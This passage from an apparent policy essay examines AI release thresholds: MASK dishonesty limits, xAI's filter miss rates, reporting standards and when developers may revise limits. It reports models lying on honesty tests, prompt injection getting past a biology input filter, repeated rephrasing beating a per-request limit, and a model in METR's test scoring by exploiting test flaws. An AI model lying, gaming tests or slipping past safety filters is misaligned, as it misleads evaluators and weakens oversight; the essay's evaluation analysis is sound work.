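Reporting standards could make selection easier to detect. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it state which results would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. Readers can compare the result with criteria published before the test, but if the criteria first appear with the result, readers can't rule out that one influenced the other.

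OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has a longer list of what outside evaluators should report: the claim they are testing, the exact system, its tools, the number of attempts and retries, the cost, and their checks for distorted results. The list doesn't include the date the pass limit was set or the number of versions the developer rejected. Both would fit in a few lines of a model card.

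### Whether the limit marks the danger

Suppose xAI asked Grok 4.1 Thinking a million new MASK questions and it lied on 49% of them. This test would remove the selection bias and nearly all the sampling error, and the model would pass. But the result wouldn't show why a model that lies on 49% of these questions is safe to release and one that lies on 51% isn't. The framework contains no argument for a limit of 50% rather than 25% or 10%.

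None of the remedies in the earlier sections can show that a pass limit is in the right place. Held-out data, a bootstrap correction or a simultaneous bound can only show how a system does relative to that limit.

Medical researchers can test their cutoffs against an outcome. Levis and colleagues, for example, could compare each cutoff on a depression questionnaire with a separate diagnosis. To do the same for a release limit, a developer would need many released models with different scores and a record of the serious harm each one caused. Such harm is rare, and the limit is meant to prevent it.

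AI Lab Watch argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, which introduces MASK, presents it as only a first step. These objections are about what the test measures, so they would apply even to an unbiased result.

xAI's calculation of the rate creates a further problem because it counts answers as honest when the model has no consistent belief about the question. A model that has consistent beliefs on 80% of the questions and contradicts 60% of those beliefs has a dishonesty rate of 48%, so it passes. A model that has consistent beliefs on 95% of the questions and contradicts 55% of those beliefs has a rate of 52%, so it fails, although it is less likely to contradict a belief it holds.

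The same difficulty arises with the limit of 1 in 20 (5%) on restricted questions. Grok 4.1's input filter, which blocks requests before they reach the model, missed 3% of requests about restricted biology when they were direct and 20% when they included a prompt injection (text meant to mislead the filter). The framework doesn't specify which kind of request the limit covers, so the filter is either two percentage points inside the limit or 15 outside it. The whole system may do better, because the model may refuse some requests that the filter misses.

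A limit on single requests also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, a user who rephrased the request 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how often people will try and how much damage one answer can do, neither of which more test runs can measure.

Sometimes the result depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. OpenAI's playbook describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated the length of software tasks the model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about six after METR removed successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. If a release gate had a limit of eight hours, the model would fail under the first estimate and pass under the second, and no correction for luck could settle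 which one to use. METR published both estimates, so readers can see the effect of the scoring decision.

### Changing a limit as evidence accumulates

Developers have good reasons to revise their limits. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft (2026) expects to make significant revisions as AI capabilities and the science of managing their risks advance. xAI gave a similar reason in its draft and added that the benefits of a release could outweigh a bad result on one test. For example, a model good at hacking might help defenders more than attackers.

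The history of MASK partly supports the case for letting developers change their limits. A developer that could never change a limit would have to keep its first guess, which it made when it knew least. If the original grading counted role-play as lying, the company would have kept a known error by sticking with that grading just because it had announced it. The limit may also have been a poor fit for a programming tool such as Grok Code Fast 1.

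Critics reply that a company can't be held to a rule it can change or set aside whenever a model fails. xAI explained why it accepted 71.9% only after it had the result, six days after publishing the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores company frameworks (2025) more broadly, on 65 criteria drawn from established practice in AI and industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

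The direction of a change also matters. If a company tightens a limit after seeing a result, the model's margin shrinks, so there is little reason to suspect that the company was trying to help the model pass. If it loosens or drops the limit, or changes the grading in the model's favour, readers can't tell whether it did so out of better judgment or convenience, even when the new rule is an improvement.

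A developer can revise a limit without losing the reader's trust if the new version applies only to models it hasn't tested yet. The current model then passes or fails under the old rule. If the developer releases it despite a failure, it can say that it made an exception and explain why.

When a test changes, the developer can run at least one older model on both versions. The OpenAI playbook cites the example of METR, which added tasks to its test of task length and moved it to new software, then announced the change and evaluated models again on the new version. xAI could have done the same by running Grok 4.20 on both the modified and the regraded MASK. Readers would then know how much of the fall to 0.67% came from the new grading.
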